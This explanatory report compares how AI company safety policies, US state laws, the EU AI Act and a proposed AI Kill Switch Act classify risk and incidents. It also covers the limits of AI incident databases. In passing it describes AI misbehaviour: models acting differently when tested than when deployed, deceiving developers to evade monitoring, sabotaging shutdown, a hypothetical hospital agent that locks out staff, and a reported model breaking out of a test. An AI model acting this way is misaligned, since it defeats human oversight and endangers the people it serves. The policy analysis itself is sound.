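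| Threat scenario | AI does this with flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find, and does it much faster or more cheaply than anyone could without frontier AI |
| Enabling capability | The model can reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real collections of code |
| Test | The model attempts simple hacking puzzles and then, if it does well, attacks on realistic targets |

The rating depends on the test at the end, for which Meta's policy gives example scores.

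In the simple puzzles, the model must typically break into a single poorly defended machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Meta gives it ten independent attempts and counts the puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds (pass@10). If the model scores below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" for this kind of risk. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not deploy it until evaluators have run more difficult tests.

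This screening is more cautious than the figure of 75% might suggest. If a model has the same probability *p* of solving a puzzle on each attempt, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that solves each puzzle 13% of the time reaches 75% when given ten attempts per puzzle, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. A model can therefore fail most individual attempts and still need further testing. Meta deliberately made the early tests sensitive so that a low score would be good evidence that the danger is absent.

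On the harder tests, Meta would give a High rating if, for example, an AI agent produced working code to exploit a critical flaw in popular software, or a model completed a realistic attack on a corporate network without setting off any alarms. Astra's attack on the hardened browser looks like the kind of result Meta would rate High. Meta reserves Critical for models that could contribute to a catastrophe during continued development, or that would uniquely enable one in a way that safeguards could not prevent. Meta's definition therefore depends partly on whether safeguards can contain the danger, while OpenAI's does not, so the same label can mean different things at the two companies.

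### Which harms the policies cover

Meta includes an outcome in its policy only if it meets four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a chain of causes that leads to the outcome, and can simulate at least part of it.
- Catastrophic: the effects would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome at the same scale or cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI.
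- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the catastrophic effects at once, or would have no feasible way to stop them after the outcome occurred.

OpenAI drew on Meta's earlier policy for its criteria, which are nearly the same but also require that researchers be able to measure the relevant capability.

These criteria largely explain why the companies do not rate models by damage. If an outcome is net new, there is little or no past harm to count, and if it is instantaneous or irremediable, acting after the first case would be too late. The policies therefore concentrate on the harms for which a damage-based threshold would work worst. Meta uses other safety processes for harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly repair, and a record of damage might be much more useful for some of those.

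Large-scale fraud is a partial exception, because criminals already commit it without AI. Meta includes it when AI could make scams much cheaper or faster to run. Its experts study current scams to find what limits the criminals, such as the work of managing thousands of fake accounts, and then test whether a model could remove that limit. Meta does not propose to rate a model by victims' losses.

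For loss of control over AI, Meta instead looks for failures of the measures that keep AI under control, because it thinks listing every catastrophe that might follow would be unrealistic. This resembles the part of the International Nuclear Event Scale that rates an event by how many layers of defence have failed. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour after deployment. This would also cast doubt on Meta's other ratings, which rely on tests. Evaluators could discover the problem only by comparing test results with the model's behaviour in real use.

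### What incidents can change

Meta can use serious incidents and near misses to identify new threats to add to its policy. When it decides whether a model with safeguards is safe enough to release, it considers reported incidents involving other relevant models. Meta also publishes a preparedness report for each release and would update it if the model were involved in a major incident. The update could change the assessment, but Meta does not set a number of incidents or amount of damage that would automatically move the model to another tier.

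OpenAI likewise calls past deployments an important source of information, but says companies may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred. It also has a commitment close to an incident trigger. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it will check that evidence and review whether they are sufficient.

A company that uses incidents this way can learn of a danger from an incident with another company's model, even if nobody has established exactly how much the model contributed. But the company alone decides whether the incident changes anything.

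### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The clause closest to a damage-based threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic fears that such systems could make all the other dangers develop very quickly. It considers its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automation.

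Tests had become less helpful for assessing this danger. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it wanted. The overall speed of progress is another source of evidence, and it reflects AI's actual effect on research.

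Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as double the usual rate of progress, or two years' normal progress in one. Progress of this kind multiplies from year to year. Suppose a company normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year and also makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. At double the rate, it would fit two such years into one and scale up by about 9 × 9 = 81 times. A scale-up of 18 times, though twice the usual figure, would be only about 1.3 times the usual rate, because log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.3.

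Doubling the productivity of researchers would not necessarily meet Anthropic's threshold, because researchers might write code twice as fast and still wait just as long for computers to run their experiments. Version 3.0 of the company's policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year, and some readers were unsure whether this meant progress itself or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities.

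Version 3.4, in July, added a stricter comparison. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration if it continues.

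The new wording settled whether AI would cross the threshold by only keeping progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed sharply, perhaps because new ideas had become harder to find, but AI tools kept the overall pace constant. Although AI would then be having a dramatic effect compared with a world without it, Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which better AI produces better AI ever faster. If other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, there may be good reason to expect steady progress instead.

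### Progress in a world nobody observes

Some invented cases show how the rule works. The figures are years of normal progress achieved in each calendar year.

| Case | Without AI's help | Observed | Does it cross the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 1 | No |
| AI cancels out a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| AI doubles the pace | 1 | 2 | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely |
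| Extra computing power doubles the pace | 2 | 2 | No |

Anthropic can measure only the observed rate of progress, and even that is difficult. The rate alone doesn't show how much AI contributes. Steady progress could mean that AI is contributing nothing or that it is preventing a severe slowdown, and a doubling could come from AI or from extra computing power. Someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

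Anyone who rates AI by damage faces the same difficulty. The number of successful cyberattacks might stay constant because AI has made no difference, or because better defences have offset more capable attackers. It might double because of AI, or because there are more criminals. A tornado surveyor can usually assume that a house would still be standing if the tornado had missed it, but it is rarely as safe to assume that damage would not have happened without AI.

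Capability tests also need a comparison, but evaluators can create one by giving some volunteers access to a model and similar volunteers only older tools, then comparing how well the two groups perform a task. A company, however, cannot rerun its last year of research without AI. It could experiment on individual tasks, but the results might not reveal much about overall progress, for the same reason that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress.

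Anthropic's July wording reduces this problem but does not remove it. The fastest past rate is on record, so the company does not have to imagine it. Steady progress at or below that rate cannot qualify, however much AI has contributed. But if progress does double, Anthropic still has to decide whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause. This is a much lower standard than proving that the acceleration would not have happened without AI. A low standard suits an early warning, although it will also produce more false alarms.

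This part of the threshold excludes a constant pace of progress, so a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without crossing it, as long as something else held progress back. If that obstacle disappeared, the pace might rise very quickly. The company would not necessarily cross the other part of the threshold, which concerns replacing the whole research staff, in time to be warned of the rise.

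OpenAI has a similar rule for Critical capability in self-improvement. A model can qualify through a leading indicator, which is the ability to act as a superhuman research scientist. It can also qualify through a lagging indicator, which is that the model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months. OpenAI's example is making the advance from its o1 model to o3 in only four weeks. The fixed 2024 baseline makes the comparison easier, but OpenAI would still have to establish that the model caused the speed-up, and by definition it could not do so until months after the speed-up began.

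Neither company's rule is strictly based on damage. Faster research is an effect of AI and may be dangerous, but a system can speed up research before it harms anyone.

Anthropic's threshold is met if the company expects the acceleration, even if it has not observed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic amended its share prospectus on 10 November 2026 to announce that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus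 concerns the direction of the company's research.

The outside reviewer METR had extensive access to private data when it assessed part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the prospectus amendment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

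For AI at this level, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and carry out ambitious security research. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model above the threshold and has significant parts removed from the public version. This review requirement applies to individual models, so it is poorly suited to a decision about the general pace of progress. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic had recognized in October that it might need to add measures on the speed of research to its policies on dangerous models, and it planned to produce a framework for these measures by mid-January 2027.

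## Which laws respond to harm done, and which to capability?

California, New York and the European Union decide in advance which AI models fall under their strictest rules, mainly by how much computing power was used to train them. They also describe the harm that developers should try to prevent and require developers to report certain incidents. None of these laws automatically puts a model in a stricter class because it has hurt people, although in the EU an incident can lead to a new risk assessment and possibly a recall. A bill in the US Congress would let the federal government shut down a model after an incident. The US Commerce Department has already forced two models offline because it feared what people might do with them.

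| | California | New York | EU (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Same as California | No minimum |
| Harm to prevent | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as California | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with no set figure |
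| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

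California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier safety policy that explains how it judges whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore gives legal force to thresholds that companies write themselves. It doesn't require a company to promise to move a model to a higher tier after a certain kind of incident, but a company that made such a promise would have to keep it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

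Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the harm shown in the table. OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for severe harm. SB 53 also covers only harm that comes about because a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without AI, so it roughly counts only the model's marginal contribution.

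Because the figures describe a risk, developers have to consider them before a model hurts anyone. For actual events, SB 53 has a separate term, "critical safety incident", which covers any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
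- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the item on catastrophic risk uses the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Developers must report a theft of weights or a loss of control if it injures even one person. Deception counts even if it hurts nobody, so developers must also report some near misses.

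Under California's SB 53, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office can pass reports on to other agencies, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymized summary each year. The law gives the office no power to restrict or recall the model. The legislature wrote that reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", so it sees incidents partly as evidence of what models can do, much as surveyors use damage to estimate wind speed.

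New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026. They bring the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same four kinds of incident but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. This period begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait to report until it has finished investigating. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and it may later require developers to provide more information after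 an incident.

Large developers will also need to file a disclosure statement before they can develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A poor safety record would not by itself prevent a company from filing one.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's compute threshold is only a presumption. The Act targets models with "systemic risk", which is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under the definition that accompanies *Article 55*, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and safety. Regulators can therefore use past harm to help show that a risk is systemic, but they do not have to wait for harm to occur.

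Companies can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter had assumed that the rules for systemic risk would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider updating the threshold and adding measures of capability, but did not suggest that harm should bring a model into scope.

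The EU sets a much lower threshold for a serious incident than California does for a catastrophe. The European Union (2024) counts any incident or malfunction that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

Companies that sign the code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and, according to the law firm BCLP, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They have ten days for a death and up to 15 for other serious harm. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, notes that the two-day deadline applies even if there is only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption. That standard is much weaker than the but-for test, and it suits a report meant to start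 an investigation.

The first report may therefore contain little. The Future of Life Institute (2025) explains that the company must add updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then file a final report within 60 days. Its reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Signatories must also watch for incidents that others have found, for example in the news or in public incident databases.

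The code goes further than the two state laws because an incident can lead to a new risk assessment. Signatories set risk tiers in advance, decide what safeguards each tier needs, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. After release, they must keep assessing the risk, taking serious incidents into account. If the new evidence calls for it, they repeat the full assessment, and if they find the risk unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again. A company may also have to review its whole safety policy after incidents or near misses.

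A reassessment might move a model to a higher tier, but the code does not set a number of deaths or incidents that would require the move.

The Commission can also act against a model itself. Under *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act, it may ask a company to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An incident could prompt such a request, but so could a worrying test result, since the article doesn't require an incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, a year after the rules for general-purpose models took effect.

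The European Union's AI Act links incidents to government action most directly in Article 73, which requires the national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident involving a "high-risk" AI system. Most high-risk systems are classified that way because of what people use them for, such as screening job applicants or controlling safety equipment. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for systems covered by existing product-safety laws to August 2028.

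### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices. Its scope would therefore depend on compute and revenue, though the Secretary of Homeland Security would update it every year and consider what the systems can do.

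The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. This means any of the following:

- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
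- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

The House AI "kill switch" bill would let the Secretary issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, so alarming test results alone would not be enough. This is narrower than the description in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which said the bill would let the government shut down or slow models that it deems too dangerous. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending one user's access to shutting the system down. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20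 million a day.

If the bill passed, the figures of 10 deaths and $100 million would be closer to a damage-based threshold than anything in the other laws, because crossing them could lead to restrictions. But the Secretary could choose not to act, and three of the four kinds of covered incident require no damage.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. Testers often try to make a model disobey or hide something, and without the exclusion they might have to report every success. But lawmakers introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident, apparently the break-in at Hugging Face, that began in such a test. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a model had gone beyond the test's intended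 boundaries. The bill does not settle whether the exclusion would cover a similar event. OpenAI could argue that it would, and the government could answer that a test is no longer controlled once a model has broken into another company's computers.

The bill is under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including performance monitoring requirement* (2026). PolicyRisk shows that Chris Pappas joined the bill's sponsors on 19 October.

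### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from them, without waiting for an incident. The ban included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman explain that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

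The department cited national security. Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, reports that officials feared users could jailbreak the models (bypass their safeguards) and use them maliciously. Thomas and colleagues describe a wider concern that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced AI.

These reasons concern capability and weak safeguards, and none refers to harm the models had already done. In effect, the government forecast risk without having published a threshold from which Anthropic could have known in advance what it had to avoid. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic disagreed with the government's handling and complained that the directive lacked specifics.

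An executive order the same month called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. Because the public has not yet used the model, officials can learn about its abilities and safeguards but not its effects on the public. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's actions amount to licensing in practice. For example, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

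### One accident under each set of rules

Suppose an AI agent manages backup power for a chain of hospitals in California, New York and Germany. The agent uses a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing power to train. The model's developer earns billions of dollars from it and has signed the EU's code. In March 2027, during a storm, the agent disobeys the hospitals' instructions and switches off generators to save fuel. It also locks out the staff who try to stop it. Power returns the same day, but 12 patients have died and the damage comes to $150 million.

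Suppose also that Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act unchanged and that its rules are in force.

| Rules | Does the accident qualify? | What the developer must do | What could happen to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, as a loss of control that caused deaths | Report within 15 days | No restriction under SB 53 |
| New York | Yes, for the same reason | Report within 72 hours | No restriction under the RAISE Act |
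| EU code and AI Act | Yes, one death is enough | Report within 10 days, send updates and reconsider the risk | The Commission could request a restriction or recall |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, on both deaths and damage | Report within 15 days | Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
| US export controls | They have no harm figure | Nothing, unless the government issues an order | Commerce could bar foreign nationals from using it |

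The accident falls far short of a catastrophe as California and New York define it, with less than a quarter of the death threshold and 15% of the damage threshold. It qualifies in those states only because of how the patients died, and the developer might dispute that it qualifies at all, since neither state defines "loss of control". If the agent still endangered patients, both states would also require a warning within 24 hours. In the EU, the deadline would be two days if the disruption to the hospitals were serious and irreversible.

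The result changes if a criminal uses the same model to learn how to attack the hospitals' power controls, then carries out the attack personally with the same toll. The developer would probably have nothing to report in California or New York, because nobody has lost control of the model or stolen its weights, and 12 deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe. The developer would still have to report to the EU, where an indirect contribution to a death counts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, lawyers could argue over whether the model's advice "causes" deaths when a human chose to act on it.

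Training compute can matter more than the number of deaths. If the model had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under California's or New York's law. The developer would have no duty to report the original accident in either state, even if 1,200 patients had died. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. Its legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

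## What can records of AI incidents say about the system behind them?

Records of AI incidents can prove that a kind of harm is possible, and the better ones describe how it happened. They are a poor guide to which systems are more dangerous, because the number of recorded incidents also depends on how many people use a system and how closely it is watched. Reports under the new laws go to governments, so public databases still rely mostly on news stories.

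### From an event to a database entry

Suppose a criminal uses AI to clone a woman's voice and tricks her father into sending money. For the case to enter an incident database, the father must discover the fraud, someone must suspect that the voice came from AI, someone must tell the police or a journalist, and the story must reach a person or program that adds it to the database. If each of these four steps happens half the time, only one case in sixteen is recorded. An editor or a program then decides what kind of harm it was and how serious.

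The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that played a part in it, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The system need not be the main cause, but editors check whether the harm or near harm would have happened without it (the but-for test). They don't rule on whether a claim is true, so an entry records a public allegation, and many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

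Editors also decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Twenty articles about one crash count as one incident. A coordinated campaign of thousands of fake posts may also count as one, although editors can list part of it separately if that part is useful and well documented.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates actual harm (incidents, serious incidents and disasters) from potential harm (hazards and serious hazards) in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects news reports of both, and uses AI to write the explanations of how it classifies events.

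The two collections can treat the same event differently. The OECD monitor lists an incident in which ClarityCheck, an AI-powered face search service, left a database unsecured and exposed more than 9 million face images. Atherton and McGregor's rules would probably exclude it, because a conventional security mistake, not the AI, exposed the images.

### Counts and severity scores

The AI Incident Database had just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed it. Atherton reports in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that its editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, with incident numbers reaching 1,618. The database's page on *Chatbot developers* now includes an Incident 1783.

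The OECD monitor had about 17,629 entries in September 2026, roughly ten times as many. It also includes hazards, so it didn't necessarily record ten times as much harm. One entry that month was about a warning from China's minister of state security.

Neither total shows how serious the harm was. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to about 1,600 entries in the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm in 13 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm. Each category has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic.

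The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that a Negligible rating for one type of harm can mean that none was reported, so a fraud that ruins someone financially may still be rated Negligible in most other categories. An earlier version of the tracker had ten categories, and its *Harm Severity* page reported only one incident above Negligible for direct environmental damage. The page also showed that the share of Negligible ratings for toxic and malicious content had fallen each year for seven years, which could mean that the harm was getting worse or that people had stopped submitting minor cases.

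Readers also can't simply add the ratings together, because the AI Incident Database does not claim that a given level represents the same amount of harm in different categories. It has no common unit for a privacy breach and a broken leg, whereas tornado surveyors can compare a wrecked barn with a wrecked motel by converting both into wind speeds.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how reliable the classifications were. Two experts independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers. The researchers compared eight language models with those answers. For severity they used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones:

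kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two experts scored 0.31 on severity before their discussion, so their disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. Several models agreed with the final answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a language model can replace a human reviewer here, but it also means the human standard is low. Ten incidents are too few to settle the matter, and a difference of one severity level between two incidents may reflect the reviewer more than the harm.

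### Why the system with more incidents may be safer

Atherton warns against reading the database's clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Atherton had searched the local press and worked backwards after seeing reports of manipulated media around the country's election. Searching another country's press in the same way might have produced a similar cluster.

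*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that determine a raw count: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much people use the system, and how often each use leads to harm. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share recorded

Someone rating a system mainly wants to know the harm per use. Take two invented AI assistants:

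| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 400 million | 5 million |
| Recorded incidents | 80 | 10 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 0.2 | 2 |
| Actual rate if the database catches half of A's incidents and a tenth of B's | 0.4 | 20 |
| Actual rate if it catches a twentieth of A's incidents and all of B's | 4 | 2 |

Assistant A has eight times as many recorded incidents as B but a tenth of the recorded rate per use. If A is famous and journalists follow it closely, the true gap in rates is even larger, as the fourth row shows. But if B's users are hospitals that report every incident, while A's are private individuals who rarely report any, A does more harm per use. Dividing by uses helps only if the share of incidents recorded is similar for both systems or somebody can estimate it for each.

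Good data on use makes it possible to track the safety of air travel. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI has no equivalent of the passenger mile. One "use" could be a spelling question or an agent's full day of work on a company's servers. Developers can count requests to models they host, but nobody can count the uses of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

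Trends in incident rates are easier to estimate than the rates themselves. If recorded incidents double while use triples, the recorded rate falls by a third, even if nobody knows the exact amount of use. The 2026 framework therefore classifies combinations of trends in harm and exposure. It still has to allow for changes in reporting, since a new law or a famous case could double the count by itself.

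Better incident reporting would help more than better calculations from existing records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, covering topics such as how they handle near misses and when they require reporting. Mandatory reporting with a clear threshold could make the share of incidents recorded more similar across AI systems, although companies might still hide incidents.

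### From a product to a model

A risk tier usually applies to a particular model, but many incident records name only a product. Of the 11 entries on chatbots in the May to July batch, at least seven name ChatGPT in the title, and one names a specific model, GPT-4o. OpenAI has changed the models behind ChatGPT many times. Without the date of each conversation and the user's settings, an investigator may be unable to tell which model was responsible.

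Records also show little about how much a person contributed. One entry describes a stabbing that injured three pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The attacker reportedly planned it with ChatGPT's help. Without a chatbot, the attacker might have planned it just as well with a search engine, or might have given up. The incident belongs in the database if it meets the but-for test, but a rating would need an estimate of how much the model increased the chance or severity of the attack.

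Counting incidents also overrepresents harms that are easy to see. Systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Only 11 of the 148 new incidents involved AI agents, cybersecurity or related misuse. A rating based on counts could therefore rank an image generator as more dangerous than a model such as Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

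Some harm never appears as an incident. Suppose a hiring program reviews a million applications from older workers and reduces their chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. They receive 20,000 fewer interviews, but no individual applicant can tell whether the program made the difference, so only a statistical study could reveal the harm. The AI Incident Database would classify such a study as an "issue" rather than an incident unless it identified particular cases. The MIT tracker also excludes harm that builds up over many events, such as lost jobs.

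### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks should be among the easier harms to rate, since they are frequent and many companies have to report breaches. Attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, and many attackers appear to have used AI.

When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched its annual report on 3 November, it had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, does not give the number of attacks or the share that involved AI.

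The NCSC attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. They are faster and more thorough than people and cost little to run, but the weaknesses they exploit are not new. A skilled attacker could have carried out many of these attacks by hand, but it is hard to estimate how many that attacker would have had the time and patience for, and therefore how much the frameworks add. The frameworks also generate a lot of detectable activity, so defenders may notice a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of others.

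Japan has better figures. Its Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorized access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day in October, up from about 10 a day in September. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

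At September's pace, the commission would have received about 162 reports in those 16 days. AI's share of the total is:

share due to AI = (reports received − reports expected without AI) ÷ reports received

If AI caused the whole increase from 162 reports in September to 830 in October, and none of the September reports, its share of the October reports is (830 − 162) ÷ 830, or about 80%. But nobody knows how many October reports there would have been without AI. If AI was also behind half of September's reports, the number expected without AI falls to 81 and AI's share rises to 90%. If a single attack on a shared supplier, carried out without AI, led to 400 of the October reports, the number expected without AI is 562 and AI's share is 32%.

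A supplier attack on that scale is realistic. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that an attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service of the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. MM Research Institute, a private firm, counted only 237 breaches of all kinds that month, so it evidently did not count each affected company separately. Japan had either a few hundred breaches in November or more than two thousand, depending on whether each affected company counts as a breach.

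Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that AI is thought to have helped with many of the breaches up to mid-October, but it does not give the proportion or name the models involved. Its figures are strong evidence that cyberattacks became a bigger problem in Japan, but they cannot support a higher tier for any particular model.

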